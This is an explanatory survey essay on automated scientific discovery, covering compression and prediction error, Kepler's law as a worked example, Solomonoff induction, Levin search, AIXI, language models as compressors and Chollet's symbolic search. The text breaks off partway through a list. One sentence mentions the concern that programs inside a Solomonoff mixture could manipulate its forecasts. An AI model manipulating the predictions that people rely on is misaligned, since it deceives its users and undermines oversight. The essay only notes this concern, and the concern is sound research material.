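# Automated scientific discovery and the general model-finding system: what it could do and whether it leads to powerful AI

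## What a model-finding system is, and the argument about it

A model-finding system is a computer system that takes observations and returns a compact model, meaning a formula, program or other rule that predicts further observations. For example, it would take a table of the planets' distances and orbital periods and return a law of planetary motion. Such a system is general if it works on any kind of data, including telescope observations, hospital records, share prices and the training logs of a neural network.

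Attempts to automate discovery go back to the 1960s, when Joshua Lederberg, Edward Feigenbaum, Carl Djerassi and colleagues at Stanford worked on automating mass spectrometry, a method for identifying chemicals. In the 1970s Herbert Simon developed Bacon, a program for scientific discovery. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* and judge that by 2023 machine learning had done well at games, classification and protein folding but had not found a new fundamental law of nature. Systems have since taken on more of the research process. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey systems that read the literature, form hypotheses, plan and run experiments and analyse the results, using each round of evidence to guide the next.

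Some researchers argue that a general model-finding system would be able to do the work of a scientist in every field, and would therefore be a very powerful AI. The argument relies on a few ideas from statistics and information theory.

### Models and prediction error

*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) describes the goal of science as finding a function f such that y = f(x), where x is an experimental set-up and y is its outcome. Such a function, or model, predicts the outcomes of set-ups that nobody has tried, which a record of past experiments cannot do. An almanac could list the loads under which earlier bridges collapsed, but the builder of a new bridge would have to look up the most similar old one and assume that the new one would behave the same way.

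Prediction error is the gap between what the model predicts and what people observe, and its size depends on the rule for measuring it. A common rule for numerical predictions is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and observations. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an error of two seconds counts four times as much as an error of one second.

Log loss suits predictions stated as probabilities. If a model gave probability p to what actually happened, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for an event given even odds and about 10 bits for one given a chance of one in a thousand. Burfoot shows the need for such a rule with a story about a physics lecturer and a self-styled shaman, who compete to predict how long a ball will stay in the air. She predicts 2 seconds, and he predicts anything between 1 and 30. The ball lands after 2.134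 seconds, and the shaman declares victory because only his prediction includes that time. Burfoot then reads the lecturer's forecast as a bell curve around 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the shaman's interval spreads its probability evenly, her forecast put about 35 times as much probability density on the actual result as his did, an advantage of about 5 bits on a single throw.

Developers of language models also use log loss, because these models predict text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A model that gives equal probability to eight possible next tokens has a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8. Lower is better for both measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. His *Perplexity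 and Intelligence* (2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

### Why a perfect fit can predict badly

Johannes Kepler knew of six planets. The *Table* of solar-system planets from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives their distances from the Sun in astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's distance) and their orbital periods in years. By Kepler's third law of planetary motion, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance. In these units the constant of proportionality is 1, so a planet at distance *a* has a period of *a* × √*a*.

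| Planet | Distance (AU) | Recorded period (years) | Period from Kepler's law | Correction to the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 | 0 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.87 | −1 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 29.45 | +1 |

Suppose a system knows nothing of Kepler and simply looks for the curve with the smallest error on these six planets. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that for any *n* points, there is a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 that passes exactly through all of them. For six planets, this polynomial has degree five, and its error on the table is zero, which is lower than the error of Kepler's law. Uranus, which was unknown to Kepler, provides a test. It lies 19.191 AU from the Sun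 and takes 84.02 years to complete an orbit. Kepler's law predicts 84.07 years, while the polynomial predicts about minus 590 years.

This kind of failure is called overfitting. The model adapts to chance features of one sample and loses accuracy on other data. Here the chance feature is mostly which six distances were in the table. In noisy data, the free coefficients of a flexible curve also fit the noise. Zenil and colleagues see the same danger in deep neural networks, which often have far more adjustable parameters than there are data points, and whose training drives the error on past data to zero. Many such networks still predict new data well, so counting parameters is not enough to tell whether a model has overfitted. The usual check is to test the model on data held back from training.

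### Description length

Another way to guard against overfitting is to penalize a model for its complexity. In the simplest version, which Grünwald sets out, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one with the smallest description length, L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the hypothesis's help. L(D|H) is the log loss again, because an optimal code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome to which the hypothesis gave probability p.

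To illustrate the sum with the planets, suppose one astronomer already has the six distances and another wants to send her the six periods. Each period in the table has four digits and a decimal point. Four digits have 10,000 possible values, which fit into 14 bits, and another 2 bits can mark the position of the point. At 16 bits a planet, the plain list takes 96 bits.

He can instead send Kepler's law and then correct its errors. With an agreed alphabet of 32 mathematical symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, so the formula's four symbols (multiply, *a*, square root, *a*) take 20 bits. His colleague uses the formula to compute each period to four digits, and then needs only a correction to the last digit. Each correction takes 4 bits, which is enough for any whole number from −7 to +8, so the six corrections take 24 bits. The whole message is then 44 bits, and the saving is 52 bits.

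The law takes 20 bits however many bodies it covers, and each new body takes 4 bits where the plain list needs 16. The saving for *n* bodies is 12*n* − 20 bits. Uranus and Neptune bring the number of bodies to eight, and Pluto brings it to nine. *Appendix F*, a data table from the University of Central Florida, supplies three more dwarf planets: Haumea, Makemake and Eris. Their corrections all fit in 4 bits when every period is rounded to four digits.

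| Bodies | Plain list (bits) | Law plus corrections (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| 6 | 96 | 44 | 52 |
| 8 | 128 | 52 | 76 |
| 12 | 192 | 68 | 124 |

For a single planet, the law takes more bits to state than it saves, and no one could tell it from a coincidence. The fifth-degree polynomial needs no corrections on the six planets, but its six coefficients, at 16 bits each, take as many bits as the plain list, so it compresses nothing.

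The exact figures depend on the choice of code. With a different alphabet, Kepler's formula might take 30 bits. But Grünwald cites a theorem that the length of the shortest description differs by at most a constant between any two general-purpose programming languages, however long the data. The constant hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but with six planets it could decide which of two closely matched models is chosen.

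Counting the model's length also prevents a form of cheating. In another of Burfoot's stories, a physicist's theory compresses a set of experimental results to 3.3 billion bits, and a rival theory compresses them to 2.1 billion. The physicist then finds that the rival's decoding program takes up 6.7 billion bits, which brings its total to 8.8 billion. Her own program is negligibly small, so her total stays at 3.3 billion. The problem is harder with large neural networks, because the length of the model depends on how precisely one writes down its parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes a way round this, called the prequential code. The code scores a learner on each new observation before the learner trains on it and adds up the losses, so nobody has to write the parameters down.

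### What zero error can mean

Prediction error can't reach zero when the measurements are noisy. In Burfoot's example, the flight times scatter around the Newtonian value with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. If that scatter is pure chance, even the true law has an average squared error of 0.09. The error that remains even with the true model, because of noise, chance or unmeasured causes, is called the irreducible error.

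Log loss has a similar floor. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A forecaster who knows those odds exactly still loses about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits in all. A better model can reduce only the excess over this floor. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls this excess redundancy, meaning the extra code length compared with a code built from the true distribution of the data. A perfect model-finding system would bring the redundancy per observation towards zero as data accumulated.

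But the floor is usually unknown, and an undiscovered cause looks just like noise. Jupiter's correction in the planetary table is an example. Kepler's law ignores the planet's own mass, while Newton's version adds it to the Sun's. Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass, or about a thousandth of the Sun's, and including it shortens the predicted period from 11.87 years to the recorded 11.86. A system that dismissed the last digit as measurement error would have missed Newton's correction.

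### The argument in four steps

The case for a general model-finding system as a route to powerful AI has no single founding text. Different writers supply its parts.

1. *Scientific theories are concise predictive models.* Burfoot states this most plainly; Zenil and colleagues dispute that prediction is enough, since in their view fundamental science needs causal explanations.
2. *A general system would find such models in any field.* Zenil and colleagues hope for something close to this, a discovery loop that works across domains; Burfoot rejects the general-purpose compressor and wants a specialised one for each kind of data, according to a review on an investor's blog, Bayesian Investor's *Science as Compression* (2016).
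3. *The fields include engineering, human behaviour and the design of AI.* Burfoot expects compression to yield economic theories and tools for engineers, and Zenil and colleagues think automated discovery could advance AI itself; Bayesian Investor doubts that it would work on financial markets.
4. *So the system would be powerful.* Pachocki comes nearest to saying this when he ties lower perplexity to transformative capabilities; Guo and colleagues expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results.

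There is a mathematical limit on how general a model-finding system can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a set of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Grünwald explains that no method can find that program for all data, so every practical method has to search a narrower language of descriptions, such as polynomials, and will miss some regularities. Burfoot observes that a method that could always find it would make theoretical physicists unnecessary, because experimenters could feed in their measurements and read off the best theory. The limit rules out a perfect system but does not rule out a very good one, which is all the argument needs, because human scientists do not find the shortest program either. Burfoot himself describes science as a series of ever better approximations to an optimum that nobody can reach. Two approaches to the problem are Solomonoff induction,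 an uncomputable ideal that weighs every program consistent with the data, and symbolic regression, a practical search for short formulas.

Bayesian Investor raises a different kind of doubt, about markets. A database of share prices may hold millions of numbers but only one or two bubbles. Judging by the blogger's own data, crashes like the dot-com one happen every twenty years, but judging by history books, they happen closer to once a century. With so few examples, several hypotheses might compress the data about equally well, and none by much. If so, the system might be able to model human behaviour in principle but find little until someone collected much broader data.

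The claim that good theories lead to power needs a further assumption, which Burfoot calls the Reusability Hypothesis: theories that people develop only to describe the world turn out to be extraordinarily useful. His examples include Maxwell's electrodynamics, which led to many electronic devices. History supports him, but in each case engineers had to turn the theory into something useful, and Burfoot classes engineering as a separate activity with its own test, whether the device works. A model that predicts how any proposed engine will perform is a great help to its designer, but someone still has to propose the engine.

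Language models are the closest test of the whole argument, because their abilities in many fields rest on a single training objective, predicting text. Pachocki's perplexity figures suggest that models become more capable as they get better at this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss, or prediction error, is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. Kaplan adds that the loss does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. Language models therefore only partly support the link between prediction and power, because their usefulness in research also depends on reinforcement learning.

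How fast such a system would become powerful depends on what intelligence is. Bayesian Investor contrasts Burfoot's view that intelligence is mostly empirical knowledge with the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, which is closer to treating intelligence as a general-purpose compression tool. If Burfoot is right, a system has to learn each field separately from large databases, whereas on the institute's view one improvement to the compression tool would improve the system's performance in every field at once.

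## The case from the theory of induction

Between 1956 and 1978, Ray Solomonoff worked out an exact mathematical form for the idea of a general-purpose compression tool. His theory describes a single prediction method that learns any source of data whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. No computer can run the method exactly, so its value to the builders of a model-finding system depends on how well they can approximate it and how much computation the approximation takes.

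### From the 1956 memo to the theory of 1964

Solomonoff spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In a memo he circulated there, *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), he described most of science as a search for useful ways to categorise phenomena. Cloudy weather, for example, is a useful category because it helps predict rain. His machine would combine categories that had worked in the past into new ones, test these by prediction, keep the best and repeat the process.

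A simplified version learned from worked examples. Some showed a binary number above an identical copy, and others showed one above a copy with every digit flipped. A different sign marked each operation. The machine collected small patterns, such as "below a 1 that follows an equals sign comes a 1", and used them to fill in missing digits. Solomonoff admitted that it could learn only the most elementary operations, but he expected its successors to prove theorems, play good chess and answer questions in English. He also thought such a machine could work on improving itself, an idea he returned to in a 1985 forecast of AI's progress.

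The memo left open how to choose between patterns that fit the past equally well. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe a conversation at Dartmouth that came close to an answer. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem amounted to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues doesn't fit that description. McCarthy replied that if a machine had produced the start of the sequence, whatever it produced next would be a reasonable guess. But many machines produce the same start and then continue differently.

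Solomonoff proposed weighting each program by its length, first in a 1960 report and then in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). The 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, and he did not publish the main theorem until 1978.

### The universal prior

Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The universal prior of a string *x*, written M(*x*), is the probability that the computer's output begins with *x*. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, gives the formula as

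M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. The sum counts each program only up to the last bit that the computer has read when it finishes writing *x*, so that adding idle bits to the end of a program does not create a new one.

The universal prior gives high probability to strings with short descriptions. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives the example of a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin would produce this string with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other string of that length, but its probability under the universal prior is far higher because a very short program can print it.

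The probability that *x* continues with *y* is M(*xy*) divided by M(*x*). This calculation discards every program that fails to reproduce the data so far and counts the others by weight. Suppose only three programs reproduce the data, with lengths of 20, 23 and 25 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 4 to 1. If the shortest predicts that the next digit will be 1 and the other two predict 0, the probability of a 1 is 32/37, or about 86 percent. If a 0 then appears, the shortest program drops out, and the 23-bit program has 80 percent of the remaining weight.

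This method, Solomonoff induction, combines two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that agrees with the evidence, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. The minimum description length method of the previous section applies only Occam's razor, because it picks a single best hypothesis. According to Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, the two methods give about the same predictions when one model is much better than its rivals, but when several models have similar weights, trusting only the best one leads to overconfidence. Solomonoff also wanted to keep the lower-weighted models because scientists often build new theories from parts of old ones.

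Strictly speaking, Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor rather than an ideal model finder, because it returns a forecast from a mixture of programs. A system built on it could report the programs with the most weight as its models, and this would lose little once there was enough data to single out one program.

### How quickly the ideal predictor learns

Suppose a source produces binary digits, and a program can compute the probability of each digit from the ones before it. Call these true probabilities μ. Their Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that computes them. The predictor is given neither μ nor K(μ).

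Solomonoff's theorem limits how far its forecasts can stray from μ. The proof starts from the fact that the program for μ is itself part of the mixture, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). So for every string *x*, apart from a constant factor, M(*x*) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(*x*). Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about log loss: over the whole sequence, the predictor loses at most K(μ) bits more than someone who knew the true probabilities from the beginning. This excess is the redundancy of the previous section. For a single binary forecast, the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities is never more than (ln 2)/2 times the expected excess loss in bits. Adding up all the forecasts gives

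total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ).

Hutter states the bound in this form, plus a constant that depends on the universal computer but not on the length of the data. Solomonoff gives it as about 0.35 times the number of bits needed to describe the source. "Error" here means the distance from the true probabilities, so it excludes irreducible error.

For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is about 347, leaving the constant aside. Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 34,700, even if the data never end.

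If the source involves no chance, the limit is much tighter. Each time the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least 1 bit. If its total loss is limited to 1,000 bits, it can do this only about 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of the source's complexity.

Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The forecasts approach certainty on the digits of π and a probability of one half on the random digits, where no forecast can do better.

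Forecasts usually inform decisions, so a related bound limits the number of wrong predictions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows that if a forecaster who knows μ expects to make L errors, the universal predictor expects at most 2 ln 2 × K(μ) + 2√(L × ln 2 × K(μ)) more. For example, if K(μ) is 1,000 bits and even the true model is wrong a fifth of the time, the universal predictor is expected to make at most about 25,000 extra errors in a million predictions, or 2.5 percent. In a billion predictions, the limit falls to about 0.075 percent.

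The theorem does not specify when the errors will occur. A short program can describe a source that prints zeros for a billion digits and then follows a different rule. The bound also doesn't guarantee much when data are scarce. A telescope can supply 35,000 observations in a night, but Bayesian Investor's example of share prices has only one or two bubbles, so the data would run out long before the bound meaningfully limited the errors.

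### Why no computer can run it

Computing M(*x*) requires knowing which programs eventually print *x*, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. A computer can approach M(*x*) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no way to determine how close the estimate is.

Solomonoff shows with a short construction that no other method is both computable and just as general. For any computable predictor, one can build a binary sequence that defeats it. Each digit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence obeys a definite rule, which a program can follow by running the predictor and doing the opposite. Yet every forecast is off by at least one half, so the total squared error grows by at least 0.25 per digit and is at least 250,000 after a million digits.

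So every practical system will miss some regularities, but Solomonoff did not think this mattered much. He compared the problem to a travelling salesman's search for the shortest route through many cities. The salesman can't tell how far his best route is from the optimum, but he can always tell which of two routes is shorter. In the same way, researchers can compare two approximations to the universal prior and keep the better one.

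### Levin search and its cost

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, found a way to search through all programs without getting stuck on those that never stop. Solomonoff adapted it to induction. Each candidate program has a probability *p*, which is 2⁻ⁿ for a program of *n* bits if nothing else is known. The search goes as follows.

1. Choose a small time limit T.
2. Run each program for at most T × *p*, so that likelier programs get more time.
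3. If a program reproduces the data, stop.
4. Otherwise double T and repeat.

If a successful program takes time *t* to run and test, the whole search takes at most 2*t*/*p*. A version that runs the programs side by side takes at most *t*/*p* but needs much more memory.

For a 100-bit program, 1/*p* is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Finding such a program could take about 40 quadrillion years, even if it runs in a millionth of a second. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural (2013) considers a 400-bit source and calls the search impossible in the observed universe.

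| Complexity of the source (bits) | Limit on total squared error | Limit on expected forecasts off by more than 0.1 | Search time as a multiple of the program's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 | 690 | 10⁶ |
| 100 | 35 | 3,500 | 10³⁰ |
| 400 | 139 | 13,900 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 347 | 34,700 | 10³⁰¹ |

The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the complexity of the source, while the search time doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In theory, computation is therefore a far tighter limit than data.

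Noise makes the search harder because a program that reproduces noisy measurements exactly has to contain the noise, which can make it enormously long. A practical search would have to accept programs that fit the data imperfectly and penalize them for their errors, as the description-length method does.

Solomonoff's remedy was to let the machine learn from earlier problems. If a piece of code has worked before, the machine gives it a short name, and any new program that uses it becomes shorter and therefore more probable. In his example, a solution takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes more than 300 years. If short names halve the length of the solution's description, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸, and the search takes 100 seconds.

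Experiments on small problems support his argument. Özkural gave a system six simple functions to discover. It took 7,150 seconds when it treated each as new and 245 seconds when it reused earlier solutions. To find the fourth power of a number, the system defined squaring and applied it twice, which made that search 272 times faster. Schmidhuber (2003) reports in *The New AI* that a similar system, after training on simpler tasks, learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, for stacks of any size. These problems are far simpler than discovering a law of physics, but they show that the exponential search time applies to a searcher with no relevant experience.

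### From predictor to agent: AIXI

As the previous section noted, even with a perfect predictor of how engines behave, someone must still propose the engine. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a physicist turned computer scientist, described AIXI, an ideal agent that would both propose and predict. The agent interacts with its environment in cycles, in each of which it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible by a future date, called the horizon.

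AIXI treats each possible environment as a program *q* that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. It keeps all the programs that agree with its history and weights each by 2^(−ℓ(*q*)). For every possible plan of action, it calculates the total reward the plan would earn in each environment and averages these totals using the weights. It takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

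Suppose that an agent faces two levers, and two programs fit its experience. The 10-bit program predicts that the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing. The 12-bit program predicts that the left lever pays nothing and the right lever pays 10. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the agent assigns them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. With ten pulls left, the best plan is to try the right lever once, keep pulling it if it pays, and otherwise switch to the left. This plan earns 27.2 on average, while always pulling the left lever earns 8. The best plan therefore begins with a test of the less likely program, even though nobody told the agent to experiment.

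AIXI is the clearest theoretical case for powerful AI because it shows that predictive models, a reward and a planner are together enough for an agent that designs its own tests and acts on the results. The predictor alone is not such an agent, since the reward and the planner come from outside the theory of induction.

The guarantees are weaker for the agent than for the predictor. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it forecast, so it can learn from every mistake, but an agent's first action may permanently close off an option. Suppose one of two doors leads nowhere and locks behind the agent. If the agent has no evidence about which door it is, no method of choosing can do well in both cases. Hutter therefore says that no active agent can satisfy a bound like the predictor's.

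AIXI is also uncomputable. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most time *t* per cycle, and it outperforms any other agent within those limits. Its own computation time is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, so when *l* is 100 bits, the factor is again about 10³⁰.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that the prior depends on the choice of universal computer. The choice changes the figures by at most a constant, as with the description lengths in the previous section, and Gács and Vitányi therefore call the dependence minor. If the constant is 500 bits, it adds at most about 173 to the limit on total squared error, which is small over a million observations but large over a few hundred.

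Solomonoff defends the prior's dependence on the choice of computer as a strength. A human infant is born with expectations about the world, such as air to breathe and a language to learn, and choosing the computer lets a designer build in similar knowledge. This is a good defence of the method as engineering, but it implies that the "universal" prior works well on small data only if someone has supplied a suitable starting point.

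The objection is more serious for an agent. An unlucky choice of universal computer causes a predictor to make some extra errors, but it may lead an agent to take an action it can't recover from. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that AIXI is the most intelligent policy only if the test of intelligence uses the same universal computer as AIXI. According to an earlier critique he cites, this "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

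Bennett disputes the link between compression and intelligence. He proposes choosing the model that can complete the widest range of tasks, a property he calls weakness, instead of the model with the shortest description. In his experiments, weakness outperformed description length. His proofs assume that there is no separate interpreter between the agent and the world, so they do not contradict Solomonoff's theorem about prediction. They do challenge the inference that a system that compresses well will also act successfully.

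Another objection is that the theorem gives no bound for sources that no program can compute, as Gács and Vitányi note. Schmidhuber answers that without assuming computability, researchers could not formally specify the environment, and that physicists who write about continuous quantities manipulate only finite strings of symbols. This shows that human scientists are in the same position as the machine, but it does not show that nature is computable.

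The first step of the theorem's proof contains a better reply. The inequality between M and any computable rival holds for every string, whatever produced it. So even if the true source is uncomputable, and the universal predictor may never find it, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any computable theory by at most the theory's length in bits, plus a constant.

Neither reply helps a practical system, which can search only a small part of the space of programs. Some researchers also argue that programs in the mixture could manipulate its forecasts, a concern more about safety than accuracy. In practice the most important objection remains the amount of computation the search requires, and recent work on language models is directly relevant to it.

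### How experience buys time

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) of Amazon Web Services revived Solomonoff's idea of learning from earlier problems and applied it to language models. They consider tasks where a system can check its answers, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes given tests. A system could eventually solve these tasks without learning, by trying every answer, but experience lets it solve them faster.

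If past data shorten the description of a solution by *b* bits, the search becomes 2^*b* times faster, where *b* is the amount of information that the data and the solution share. A hint with ten useful bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster. Experience that supplied 70 bits of a 100-bit program would cut the factor of 10³⁰ to about 10⁹, which is within reach of a modern computer if each trial is quick.

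Achille and Soatto also find that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the tasks. If the world were simple, a system would soon learn all it could about how to search, and more data would not make it faster. Human text does not appear to behave this way. Under Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern, the information shared by two successive stretches of text grows as a power of their length, with an exponent of about 0.8. Doubling the length of both therefore raises the shared information by about 74 percent. Achille and Soatto explain this by suggesting that text keeps referring to an endless supply of facts, a few often and most rarely.

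Experience in chemistry speeds up a search in economics only to the extent that good solutions in the two fields have parts in common. Many such parts probably come from mathematics and programming, and few from facts about particular molecules. So a general system would gain something in every field from its experience in the others, but much of the work in each field would remain.

The theory covers only tasks whose solutions a system can check, and Achille and Soatto acknowledge that most real problems also involve learning from uncertain data. For example, it is easy to check whether a program reproduces a table of planetary periods, but not whether it will predict the next planet's period. They also warn that a very large model with plenty of computing time can score well by brute force while learning little that transfers to other tasks, and they compare such a model to a savant. They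 would measure success per unit of time or computation, and they think that curves of accuracy or prediction error against model size can mislead, which is a reason not to read too much into perplexity alone.

### Language models as compressors

Language models offer a practical test of how well one predictor can handle many kinds of data. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, provided that the sender and receiver run the same model. *Information Capacity* (2025) notes that the expected length of the compressed file then equals the loss that developers minimise in training.

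Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained primarily on text, compressed images and speech better than PNG and FLAC, which were designed for images and audio. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, against 58.5 percent for PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 percent, against 30.3 percent for FLAC.

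The result supports the claim that general predictors are possible, with two qualifications. First, the percentages leave out the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so by the previous section's accounting it would be a poor explanation of any small data set. This matters less if the question is whether skill transfers, since a model trained mostly on text can't have memorised the photographs. Second, the model needed human help. *LUMI* (2026) explains that a pretrained language model takes in and puts out pieces of text, while lossless image compression requires exact probabilities for image values, so engineers have to build an interface between the two.

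The advantage is larger on familiar text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that gzip, a common compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size, while methods that use language models reduce text like their training data, such as Wikipedia, to about a tenth.

Those ratios suggest how much a language model could help a search of Levin's kind. Suppose a solution takes 300 bits to write out uncompressed. At gzip's ratio it would take about 100 bits, and a search guided by gzip's probabilities would need about 10³⁰ trials. At the language model's ratio it would take 30 bits, and the search would need about a billion trials. This reduction is the best theoretical reason to think that Solomonoff's 1964 ideal has become partly practical, because a language model can supply the guesses that he wanted his machine to learn to make from experience. However, the ratio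 of a tenth applies to text that resembles the model's training data. A new law of nature may use familiar mathematics but include one step that nobody has written down, and each additional bit needed to encode that step doubles the number of trials.

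## The case for searching for short formulas and programs

A language model can supply good guesses to a search, but its own knowledge is stored in billions of parameters that nobody can read as a law. Some researchers think a general model-finding system should search directly for a law and return it as a formula or a few lines of code. The best-known advocate of this view is François Chollet, who created Keras, software for building neural networks. He now runs Ndea, a small research company, with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier.

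### Chollet's argument

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a neural network as a large curve fitted to data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the curve's parameters in many small steps to reduce the error. The fitted curve predicts well near its training data but badly far from it. A network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a great many examples, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining to sort lists of ten. A Python program of a few lines can sort lists of any length.

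Chollet explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by similarity, as when a gardener recognises a new beetle because it resembles others, and neural networks do this well. The other looks for structure that two things share exactly, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces both with one. He thinks intelligence needs both kinds and deep learning provides almost none of the exact kind. Program synthesis, the automated search for a program that meets a specification, would provide it. The specification can be just a couple of example inputs and their outputs.

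This plan works only if there are short programs for most things. Chollet argues that there are, because the world's variety comes from combining a small number of elements in endless ways. He calls this the kaleidoscope hypothesis, and one of his examples is the analogy between electromagnetism and gravity. If he is right, a system could collect reusable pieces of code in one field and use them to build models in another from very little data. He therefore measures intelligence by efficiency, meaning how wide a range of new situations a system can handle relative to the information it started with.

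In 2019 he released ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test this. Each puzzle has its own rule, illustrated by three or four pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the partner of a new grid. Chollet says that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their scores without extra reasoning rose only from 0 to about 10 percent. People easily score above 95 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76 percent at a cost of about $200 a puzzle and 88 percent at more than $20,000. Chollet objected that using so much computation was closer to cracking a code than to human reasoning, and in March 2025 his foundation released a harder version.

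Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of an interview, reports that agents built on language models had also saturated the harder version by spring 2026. So Chollet's claim that these models are helpless with anything unfamiliar now looks wrong. His point about efficiency has held up better. In the interview he attributes the models' success to training in areas such as programming, where a computer can check every answer, and doubts that this success reflects greater intelligence.

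### Ndea and symbolic descent

Ndea hopes to fit the next hundred years of scientific progress into 50 years, or even 10, and puts its own chance of success at "low, but not zero". Its founding statement describes a search for programs that "perfectly explain observed data". A perfect fit is the wrong target when measurements are noisy, and Chollet's more recent description avoids it. He says Ndea is now looking for the shortest symbolic model that accounts for the data, in line with the minimum description length principle.

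The company calls its method symbolic descent. It is supposed to do for formulas and programs what gradient descent does for parameters. Gradient descent can't choose the structure of a formula, because structure doesn't change in small steps. For example, if the multiplication sign in Kepler's law, *a* × √*a*, becomes a plus sign, Saturn's predicted period falls from 29.45 years to 12.63, and there is no formula halfway between the two. In April 2026 Ndea quoted Chollet as saying that the company was building an alternative to deep learning. According to Summify, he puts the odds of success at 10 to 15 percent. He also thinks that the core of a generally intelligent system might fit into 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge.

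Ndea joined the start-up programme Y Combinator in the winter of 2026, and Y Combinator lists its team size as 15. Ndea's posts from the first half of 2026 are mainly interviews with researchers and job advertisements, and they contain no results from symbolic descent. For now, the evidence on searching for short models has to come from other groups, who have worked on it for half a century.

### Two ways to find Kepler's law

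Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, trace symbolic regression, the search for short formulas, back to early rule-based systems such as Bacon, the discovery program of the 1970s. Bacon worked with a few rules of thumb:

1. If a quantity has the same value in every case, report it as a law.
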